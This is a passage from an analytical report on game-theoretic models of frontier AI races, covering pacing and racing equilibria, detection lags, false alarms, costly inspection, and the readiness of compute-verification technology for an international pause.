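The argument depends on racing being the worst thing a rival can do, but an outside authority could do something worse. If it took 5% of the profits of any firm that passed the threshold, the value of racing would fall from 0.233 to 0.221, slightly below that of pacing. Sabotage or losing access to chips would also invalidate the proof, because the racing firm could no longer be sure of advancing at full speed.

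A second theorem reaches a stronger conclusion under an extra condition. If the effective hazard is below the lower limit and

r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

then perpetual racing by both firms is the only outcome of any subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with them level on the threshold. In the first case, the left side is 5.3 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds.

The proof adds up the two firms' profits. Each firm can secure the racing payoff, so any equilibrium must give them at least twice that payoff in total. Under the extra condition, every other pattern of development gives them a smaller total, so at least one firm would refuse it. A single owner of both firms would also choose to race them.

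More patient firms might not meet the condition. If r were 3, the left side would be 3.3. Permanent pacing would still be impossible, but the theorem would no longer rule out temporary or one-sided restraint. The extra discounting limits how much the firms could gain in total by letting one of them build a long lead.

In the first case, the two firms are in a deadlock. They both prefer an endless race to pacing, even though they know that such a race leads to certain disaster.

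### Pacing when both outcomes are possible

Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. With a hazard of 0.8, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing.

This result extends beyond the example's exponential profits to any smooth profits that always rise with a firm's own progress, at a proportional rate of at least α, and never rise with its rival's. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability the firms will reach by pacing, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

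The cap on the hazard keeps the threat of an endless race credible, since a firm that faced a greater danger might prefer not to carry it out. Pacing can still be an equilibrium above the cap, but something other than that threat has to sustain it. The condition about every capability matters because permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, even today, if racing will become more profitable than pacing at some future capability.

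Unequal firms find restraint harder. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it is level, while the leader waits for it at the threshold. Suppose that the hazard is 0.8 and the leader is 0.05 ahead, which its rival can make up in a year. Per unit of the leader's current profit, the options are worth:

- 0.213 if the leader paces and its rival paces too after catching up;
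- 0.208 if the leader races throughout;
- 0.205 if the leader paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing.

The leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same later. The rival may or may not do so, since either response can be part of an equilibrium.

If the lead is larger than about 0.098, the leader will race even if its rival would reciprocate, because it would have to give up too much while waiting. In the KU Leuven model, by contrast, a larger lead made the front-runner more willing to pause. A front-runner that pauses in that model still has a good chance of winning, whereas a leader that slows down in this one loses its whole advantage. Above the upper limit, the two models no longer conflict, because the leader prefers to pace however far ahead it is.

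Delay can also destroy the chance of an agreement. Suppose two level firms have already passed the threshold. To return to safety, they would have to pause, earning no growth and still risking disaster until the threshold rose to their level. With a hazard of 0.8, this is worthwhile only if they are less than 0.028 above the threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in about seven months. Beyond that point, they continue to race even in the pacing equilibrium. A higher hazard of 1.2 gives them longer to turn back, but still only about thirteen months.

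Firms that can punish each other might also agree on something more dangerous than pacing. Suppose that r is 1.2 and the constant hazard is 0.6, with the other figures unchanged. Joint racing is worth 1.25 to each firm and joint pacing 1.43. There is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the threat of an endless race keeps the firms taking turns, one racing while the other waits, and each firm expects a payoff of more than 5.

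Taking turns pays because a firm's profits grow rapidly while it races and its rival stands still. This equilibrium exists when the hazard is constant, lies between the two limits, and is less than α − r. Much of the expected value comes from very large profits that firms earn only if no disaster has happened, which becomes less likely over time. A real company might value such a remote prospect less, but the example shows that developers can cooperate successfully on something other than safety.

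Another part of the second theorem is meant to bound how much danger an equilibrium can involve when r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. If one firm pauses, its rival can choose to wait in safety for a time, and by protecting its own profits the rival also protects the firm that paused. Each firm can therefore sometimes secure more than the racing payoff. Disaster would wipe out these guaranteed profits, so an equilibrium cannot expose the firms to too much risk by any given date.

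The bound may be too weak to help in practice. When α, β and r are as in the main example but g is above one half, pausing first secures no more than racing does at any constant hazard up to 4, or 40% a year. The upper bound on the chance of disaster is then the chance of disaster in a joint race, so it rules nothing out.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In another version of the model, a firm develops each system internally and deploys it after a fixed lag L. Rivals see new capabilities only at deployment, and profits and danger also depend only on deployed systems.

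A firm that breaks an agreement can then race for L units of time before its rival notices. By that time it has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival responds by racing, but it can only keep pace and never closes the gap. In the example with a constant hazard λ, the value of cheating is

(1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/(4 + λ),

where m is 3.5 + λ. The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows.

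When the hazard is 0.8, cheating is worth 0.208 if the rival notices at once, and its value rises toward 0.233 as the lag grows. Cheating and pacing are both worth 0.222 when the lag L is about 0.20, or two years if the unit is a decade. By then the cheater has a lead of about 0.1 and earns roughly 10% more than it would in a race that started level.

Pacing therefore survives a lag of up to two years in this case. The longest tolerable lag is very sensitive to the hazard:

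| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 or more | any | any |

If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms would not pace even with perfect information, so no detection lag is short enough to sustain pacing. This holds for every Nash equilibrium, including those that rely on threats a firm would not carry out. If the hazard is 1.0 or more, neither firm wants to race ahead of a pacing rival, so pacing can be sustained however slow detection is. Joint racing from a level start is also a Nash equilibrium for every lag, even when the hazard is high.

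The figures in years depend on using a decade as the unit of time. If the unit were a year, a hazard of 0.8 would give ten weeks instead of two years, but the hazard would then be 80% a year and the discount rate 500% a year. The result shows that a cutoff exists and what moves it, but calculating one for real companies would require estimates of their profits and risks.

Even without such estimates, the result gives a reason to let outsiders see systems before release. If companies admitted evaluators, as Amodei proposes, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This works only if rivals learn enough from its reports to respond. Certifying that a company's precautions are adequate would not suffice if the company could meet the standard while building up a lead.

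In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection had the drawback of encouraging distrustful firms to wait for confirmation. In this model, each firm is certain that the other is rational, so faster detection only reduces the value of cheating.

The assumption that undeployed systems are harmless is doubtful. A system that its developer uses only internally could still escape control, and Gan's model includes a separate danger from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. If secret development is itself dangerous, a developer that cheats faces the risk before it earns any extra profit. Cheating is then less attractive than the formula implies, but it also exposes the rival to a danger the rival doesn't know about.

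Publishing the research itself would go further than revealing how fast a company is advancing. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead of the others, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so they slow to the pace that would maximise their joint payoff. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

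### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee behind the lower limit also holds for more than two firms. Any firm in a larger group could race and stay at the front, so a single firm that prefers racing to pacing is enough to prevent a permanent agreement. The assumptions about what firms know and want, and about where safety comes from, matter more than the number of firms.

Firms in the model know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows either for frontier AI. If two firms disagree about the hazard, whether pacing is possible depends on the more optimistic firm's estimate. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 will race even if its rival correctly puts it at 0.8.

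Uncertainty about the hazard also favours racing. Suppose both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.1. If they knew it was 0.55, the average, racing would be worth 0.220, slightly less than the 0.222 from pacing, and they could pace. But racing is worth 0.250 if there is no danger and 0.196 if the hazard is 1.1, an average of 0.223, so permanent pacing is impossible. The chance of no danger raises the value of racing more than the chance of greater danger lowers it, because the most the firms can lose is their future profits.

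This reflects the assumption that firms care about disaster only as the end of their profits. The people who run them may care about much more. Suppose that they regard disaster as M times as bad as losing the company, valued at what it would be worth under pacing. For a constant hazard λ, pacing is then at least as good as joint racing when

Mλ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With a hazard of 0.3, M needs to be only about 1.7. If M is 10, a hazard of 0.05, or half a percent a year, is enough. Concern for anything beyond the company's own survival can therefore make pacing possible where it otherwise wouldn't be.

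However, the extra concern about disaster has to grow with profits. If leaders count disaster as a fixed loss while the company's profits grow without limit, that loss eventually becomes small by comparison. Racing then becomes more attractive than pacing at some later capability level, so permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The model has no upper limit on profits, but in a real market, where profits eventually level off, the temptation to race might peak and then decline.

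The fourth assumption is that safety advances at speed g regardless of what the firms do. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed and safety, which suggests that g might fall in a race. They find that a cautious public developer entering the market can help, among other measures. If such a developer raised g from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example with a hazard of 0.3, it would make pacing possible without changing the firms' attitudes.

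Gan's model treats safety as a stock of knowledge that research adds to and that protects later systems. In the illustrative calibration, one year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of the learning at that rate needs no dedicated computing power, so safety knowledge grows even at a company that devotes none to safety.

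Slowing down is not always safe in that model. Some of the danger comes from each month a system of a given capability is in use, and some from each advance in capability. A slower company reaches each level with more knowledge but spends longer at it. In one special case, where all the danger comes from existing systems and is the same at every capability level, slower development adds to the risk. The case for pacing therefore depends heavily on the assumption that firms at the threshold face no danger.

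Companies may also have less control over their speed than the model assumes. Gan supposes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of what a company does. Under that assumption, halving the share of computing power used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens an 18-month period of rapid AI progress to only about 22 months. An agreement to limit that share would have to cut it by much more than half to slow progress substantially.

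### Why low risk is the harder case

In this model, a higher hazard always makes pacing easier to sustain, and the impossibility arises when the hazard is low. *Racing to Ruin* has a similar pattern. When risk is low relative to the profits from progress, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, but when risk is high, it wants to stop if its rival stops.

A hazard that is low compared with the profits from speed can still be terrible for people outside the companies. At 0.3, the chance of disaster is 26% in the first decade of racing, passes one half after about 23 years and approaches certainty if the race never ends. Firms leave the danger to outsiders out of their calculations, so in some cases the public would badly want restraint that the firms cannot achieve.

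Some improvements in safety could therefore increase the risk of disaster. Suppose researchers find a better way to contain systems above the threshold, and the hazard falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the firms were already racing, this makes the first decade much safer. But if they were pacing, it removes their reason to keep pacing, and they go from no danger to a 26% chance of disaster in the first decade. In the model, work that raises the threshold faster doesn't have this drawback, because it reduces what firms lose by pacing.

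The impossibility at low risk also requires α to be greater than β, so that the firms profit jointly from racing. If most of the profit from speed comes at the rival's expense, the lower limit is close to zero. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the example reduces the limit from 0.5 to 0.25, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3. Stronger rivalry widens the range in which the firms can get stuck racing, but it also increases what they can gain from an agreement.

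Gan's figures suggest that much of the private gain from speed does come at rivals' expense. In the calibration, three companies race through the period of rapid progress in 18 months, but a rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. When they race, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. If they weren't competing for a prize, each would accept a month's delay in return for a reduction of only 0.75 points, even though it counts just a third of the shared danger. Competition for the prize accounts for the difference between the two reductions.

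This result is weaker than it appears, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. Still, a company that gains from speed mainly by beating its rivals should be willing to slow down considerably if they do the same.

Tan disputes the other half of the claim, that high risk makes restraint possible. In his model, whoever deploys AGI second gets almost nothing. He concludes that even "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race, because they do not change the winner's prize.

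That conclusion depends on his assumption that the opponent will accelerate anyway. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm expects its rival to hold back as long as the firm itself does. A warning shot that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard from 0.3 to 0.8 would make such an equilibrium possible.

A warning shot would still not by itself move the firms from racing to pacing, because racing remains an equilibrium at 0.8, so neither firm gains by changing course alone. Each would have to start expecting the other to pace at about the same time. Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead, by making the winner share the prize or by imposing liability equal to twice the cost of ruin to one player. Large enough liability could also help when the perceived hazard is low and a change in expectations would achieve nothing.

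## Secret development and the price of verification

In most of the models so far, developers see what their rivals are doing, immediately or after a delay. Governments that agreed to pause would instead depend on inspectors' reports, satellite images and electricity records. This evidence can be wrong, it costs money to collect, and collecting it can expose secrets unrelated to the pause. Any of these problems, if severe enough, can make restraint impossible even for patient developers who would both prefer it.

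### The cost of false alarms

Cartels have the same difficulty. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to keep prices high but cannot see how much the others sell. A low market price may mean that a member has cheated by selling too much, or only that demand is weak. The firms deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a set level. Nobody in the model cheats because this threat works, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms still have to fight these price wars, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

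False alarms damage a pause in a similar way. In the repeated game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose the developers' only information about each other is an alarm that may sound once a month. It sounds with probability f if both have restrained and with a higher probability d if one has raced, but it does not show which one. After an alarm, both race for a time, which reduces each one's future payoffs by X.

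Racing for a month gains a developer 2 and raises the chance of an alarm by d − f. This doesn't pay if (d − f)X is at least 2, so X has to be at least 2/(d − f). But an alarm sometimes sounds when both have restrained, and this costs each of them fX in an average month. The most that each can average is therefore

3 − 2f/(d − f).

If inspectors catch half of all violations and raise a false alarm in one month out of ten, the average payoff is 2.5. It falls to 1.7 if false alarms come in one month out of five, and to 1, no better than racing, if they come in one month out of four. If false alarms are more frequent than that, this kind of punishment cannot sustain restraint.

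The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula. Patience makes it easier to find a large enough punishment, but it does not reduce the losses from false alarms. Missed violations do much less harm. If f is 0 and δ is at least two thirds, the developers average the full 3 even though inspectors miss half of all violations.

### Evidence of who cheated

Better-designed punishments do not always help. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes partners who share the output of a joint business but cannot see how hard the others work. Each has many possible levels of effort, but there are only two possible results, so a bad result does not reveal who slacked. If the partners discount the future at all, every equilibrium falls short of the best outcome by at least a fixed amount, however patient they are. If they do not discount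 it, they can reach any efficient outcome that each prefers to the equilibrium of a single round.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin later found a condition under which the folk theorem holds again. Roughly, the public evidence must allow the players to tell statistically which of them deviated, so that they can punish one player to the benefit of another instead of punishing everyone. In the example above, the pair loses 4 in a month when both race, because together they get 2 instead of 6. If the alarm identifies A, then A can stand still for a month while B races. A loses 3 and B gains 2, so the pair loses only 1. A later alarm that identifies B can offset A's loss, and very patient developers waste almost nothing.

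Verification has to establish who broke the agreement as well as whether anyone did. Inspections of particular sites provide evidence of both, since a forbidden training run in an American data centre points to the United States. An unexplained rise in world sales of AI chips does not identify a violator, and neither does an accident involving an AI system of unknown origin.

### A pause with paid inspectors

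Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets false alarms aside. In his game, inspectors report only real violations and always name the culprit, but they cost money. The players are two countries, a leader in AI and a follower. Each either pauses or makes a secret advance, which is hidden development by a party that has agreed to pause. In the letters used for the prisoner's dilemma, T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1.0 and S is 0.6:

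| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives these payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth a further 4, or 2 if the countries share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. He chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them.

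The game has these steps:

- the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses, in which case both race;
- if the follower accepts, each country pays 27m for the inspectors;
- each country then pauses or secretly advances;
- if only one advances, inspectors catch it at an average rate of m findings a month;
- the other country, once it knows, either restarts its own programme or goes on waiting.

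A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, w, the time a country has to respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive. If the innocent country then restarts, both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If the innocent country keeps waiting, it gets 0.6. It therefore restarts, which makes its threat to do so credible.

The chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets T in that case and P otherwise, so it prefers to comply when

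e^(−mw)(T − P) ≤ R − P.

Taking logarithms turns this into a minimum level of monitoring:

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

The logarithm measures how tempting a breakout is, and with these payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the response window is 12 months, the inspectors need to average at least 0.0319 findings a month while someone is cheating.

Each country will also refuse the agreement if monitoring costs the country more than it gains by not racing. That gain is R − P, or 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

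A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to join and keep with no outside authority to compel it. In this game, a self-enforcing pause exists if and only if the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum the countries will accept. If the countries differ, the higher of their two minimums and the lower of their two maximums apply. The two limits are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, no level of monitoring satisfies both limits. Even with a longer window, a pause is not guaranteed, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

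### Deterrence with a one-in-three chance of detection

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter cheating because being caught in time would lower a country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, while success would raise it only to 3.2. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

A government might want better odds than that. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need to average 0.19 findings a month over a 12-month window, more than three times the rate both countries would accept. At the highest rate they would accept, the chance of detection in time is 49%, so the pause depends on each side having judged the other's payoffs correctly. If the rival values control more than its opponent believes, or is one of the "crazy types" in *Racing to Ruin*, inspection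 at that rate gives little protection.

### Why growing compute ends the agreement

The response window starts at 12 months but changes over time. Gan defines the follower's window as the time it would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. As it gets closer, it has less left to absorb, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

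Suppose that the follower's own research closes the gap G by a constant amount a each month, and that absorbed knowledge closes a share b of whatever gap remains. The follower then catches up after

(1/b) ln(1 + bG/a)

months. A pause freezes G, but chip factories keep working. In the scenario, installed computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts in month 18 of the pause therefore has nearly three times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. As a grows, the catch-up time shrinks towards zero.

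Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the chase, gives these figures:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Minimum monitoring (findings a month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, when the leader's visible lead is the same as it was at the start. Racing is worth 1.0, and by month 24 both countries prefer it to paying for the inspectors that a pause requires.

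This is an impossibility result about how long a pause can last. If computing power keeps growing while the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the follower's frozen capability stay the same, there is always a date after which the countries can no longer support the pause. The date itself depends on the inputs:

| Change from the main example | Critical catch-up time (months) | Last month in which a pause is possible |
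|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |

Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the maximum amount of monitoring that both countries will pay for, which halves the window they need. The game stops applying at month 31.8 because, from then on, the proposed 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

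A matched safety research term requires inspectors to check that the follower does as much safety research as the leader. This makes a pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to break out of it and will give up more to preserve it. Gan models this by lowering the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6 and adds more than six months. The size of the reduction is based on a separate simulation, in which matched research cuts the risk by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying that proportion to the game's 10% gives a rough illustration of how large the effect could be, not an estimate.

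The assumption about computing power matters most. If an agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, *a* would stay constant, the window would remain at 12 months and the agreement would not expire. Gan's motivating example is Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. With the main example's inputs, support for a five-year pause would end less than a third of the way through unless the countries also limited chips or found cheaper ways to monitor each other.

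The model's idea of a decisive breakout is also questionable. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Being overtaken is therefore a defeat only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, for example for coercion. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the model's payoffs imply.

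### Rivals that are nearly level

A pause is harder to sustain between close rivals because the leader has less time to respond. In the main example, the follower has much less computing power than the leader. If it had as much but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months and a pause could at least begin.

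If the two are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so overtaking is no longer a useful test of success. Gan supposes instead that a breakout succeeds once the cheat has gained a lead worth a certain number of months of full-speed progress at the start of the race. If the number is 12, the response window in month t of the pause is

12 log₂(1 + 2^(−t/12)).

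This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. A pause is possible until month 12.4. If a lead of six months is enough to win, a pause is never possible.

The same question applies to the leader's temptation to cheat. In the main example, the time the leader has to respond to cheating by the follower varies, but the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If the follower's time also shrinks as computing power grows, and the leader needs 12 months' worth of progress to win, support again ends at month 12.4.

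An agreement also can't last as long when the countries' shares of control are unequal. In this game, a country that expects to do badly in an open race has less to gain from a pause and is more tempted to cheat, because control is divided the same way under a pause as in a race. If the leader's share rises from 50% to 55%, the agreement's last possible month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60% it falls to 2.9. Giving the follower a larger share of control would extend the agreement.

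### When the threat to restart is empty

In the model of pacing under a shared hazard, more danger always made restraint easier to sustain. In this model, more danger can undermine the pause by removing the threat to restart. A country that detects cheating restarts only if P exceeds S, meaning that it would rather be in a dangerous race than lose safely. With the other inputs unchanged, P falls below S, which is 0.6, once the chance of catastrophe in a race between two countries exceeds about 53%. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a game of chicken. No amount of monitoring deters the cheat, because it knows that the innocent country would keep waiting even after detecting the cheating.

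Gan's scenario is in this range, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. A pause is therefore not self-enforcing at first. Safety research could make a later race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, a pause is then possible until month 10.4. The countries would have to maintain the pause for the first six months without a credible deterrent.

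Low risk causes the opposite problem. When Gan lowers the risk of developing AI at full speed from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart is credible immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries can support a pause only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 5.3. A pause therefore requires a risk high enough to make monitoring worth paying for, but low enough that a country would still race if its rival cheated.

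The game covers one round of decisions, and a country that starts cheating cannot stop. Renewing a pause regularly could make it easier to keep, for the same reasons that repetition generally helps. False alarms would make it harder to keep, as would any cost of inspection beyond the inspectors' budget. Gan leaves out those additional costs.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard that budget as negligible beside the costs of arming and war, and argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors learn. Inspections that show whether a state is complying may also show where its bases are weak or how good its other weapons are. A state needs to be transparent enough to reassure its rival, but not so transparent that the rival would do better to use what it learned to attack or start an arms race.

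In their model, one state can arm and the other can inspect it. In each round, monitoring has probability τ of detecting an attempt to arm, and it never raises a false alarm. The inspecting state can reward compliance with a better settlement of their dispute. The reward has to be large enough, and detection likely enough, to outweigh the gain from arming in secret. This transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ, while the security requirement sets a maximum.

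Suppose that the dispute is worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. A war now would give the inspecting state 5 and the other 4, and destroy the remaining 1. An attempt to arm costs 0.1, succeeds 20% of the time, and would allow the armed state to demand 8. Cheating then has an expected net benefit of 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.62. The most that compliance can earn above the value of war is the 1 that war would destroy. A cheat loses this if it succeeds, since its new weapons are then visible, or if it fails and inspectors detect the attempt. It therefore complies when

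0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.62,

so τ has to be at least 61%.

If inspections reveal nothing of military value, the states can choose any τ above this minimum. But if inspections increase the inspecting state's value from war by 0.4τ, at the other's expense, the minimum rises to 68%, because the inspected state would be weaker in a war and so would gain more by arming successfully. The security requirement now also limits τ to 78%, because no settlement can satisfy both sides once war is worth more than about 5.31 to the inspecting state. A deal is still possible with τ between 68% and 78%. If the military value of inspection rises to 0.5τ, the minimum is 70% and the maximum is 62%, so no deal is possible.

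Coe and Vaynman prove that without the second requirement, some deal is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat or how slowly the other side can respond. With perfect monitoring, a state that breaks the deal gains no head start over one that never joined it, so both sides do better by saving the cost of arming. The same is true in Gan's game, because it has no maximum level of monitoring if inspectors cost nothing. Both impossibility results depend on verification costing money or revealing secrets. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

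Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the great powers managed to limit only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These cases show that governments took the trade-off seriously, but not that it was the only obstacle, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that others put more weight on domestic politics.

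### Whether AI can be inspected safely

The physical scale of AI training helps verification, since thousands of chips and their power supply are hard to overlook. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its research. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be severe under these conditions.

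Better technology may not solve this. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains, tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, so they do not always make arms control easier. AI is one of those tools. Daley describes how harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. A state that fears this shares less, which makes its rival less certain of compliance. The rival then asks for more access, and the state's fear grows.

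He proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should separate proof of compliance from other information and the inspected party should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a determined state. Until someone does, its main contribution is to identify what would have to improve for the security requirement to stop being a constraint.

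Even with good evidence, governments must decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instrument readings did not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

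### What a pause would have to verify

The most detailed picture comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone can use to train an AI system. They measure this in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations:

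- below 10²² FLOP, training needs no approval;
- from 10²² to 10²⁴, the coalition has to approve and monitor it;
- above 10²⁴, it is forbidden.

The treaty would set a strict upper limit on training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips, the treaty would also restrict some research. Inspectors would verify compliance with those restrictions through interviews and whistleblower reports.

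The research limits and the control of chips both bear on Gan's result. Time is limited in his result because a secret project can draw on more computing power every month, whereas this treaty would bring new chips under supervision before anyone could use them. If that worked, hidden computing power would not grow with the total. But continuous access to chips and interviews with researchers are about as intrusive as inspection can be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and accept this risk because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. A government that considers such a race less dangerous might not accept the risk.

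### What is technically ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI chips by how close each is to working. Several are usable now. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95% accuracy, although researchers have shown this only where the operators cooperate. Electricity meters can roughly show how much computing a site does.

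The mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. They include tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run involved, and hardware that enforces limits automatically. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. If work began now, the counters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. He warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make it harder to supervise.

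He thinks it is enough for tampering with the hardware to leave evidence, even if the hardware can't prevent it. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard. This fits the theory, in which a moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter. False alarms remain a concern. According to Ansari, no published study gives the rate at which electricity monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. That rate is the f in the earlier formula, and if it is more than half the rate of correct detection, these alarms cannot support restraint by themselves.

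In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about part of the problem. They compare eight proposed agreements and divide verification into three tasks: supervising declared facilities, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They consider the first two technically feasible today. Only a few companies make advanced chips, the memory they use and the machines that print them, so inspectors could follow production closely and governments could halt it if tracking failed. Their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles.

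Supervision is feasible partly because it has a simple fallback. If inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator can switch them off. Verifying that a machine is off is much easier than verifying that it is running only permitted work, and it reveals far less about the owner's secrets. A complete stop would therefore be easier to verify at declared sites than an agreement to pace development, which depends on immature technology for telling one kind of computation from another. But a complete stop would also prevent the chips from serving customers.

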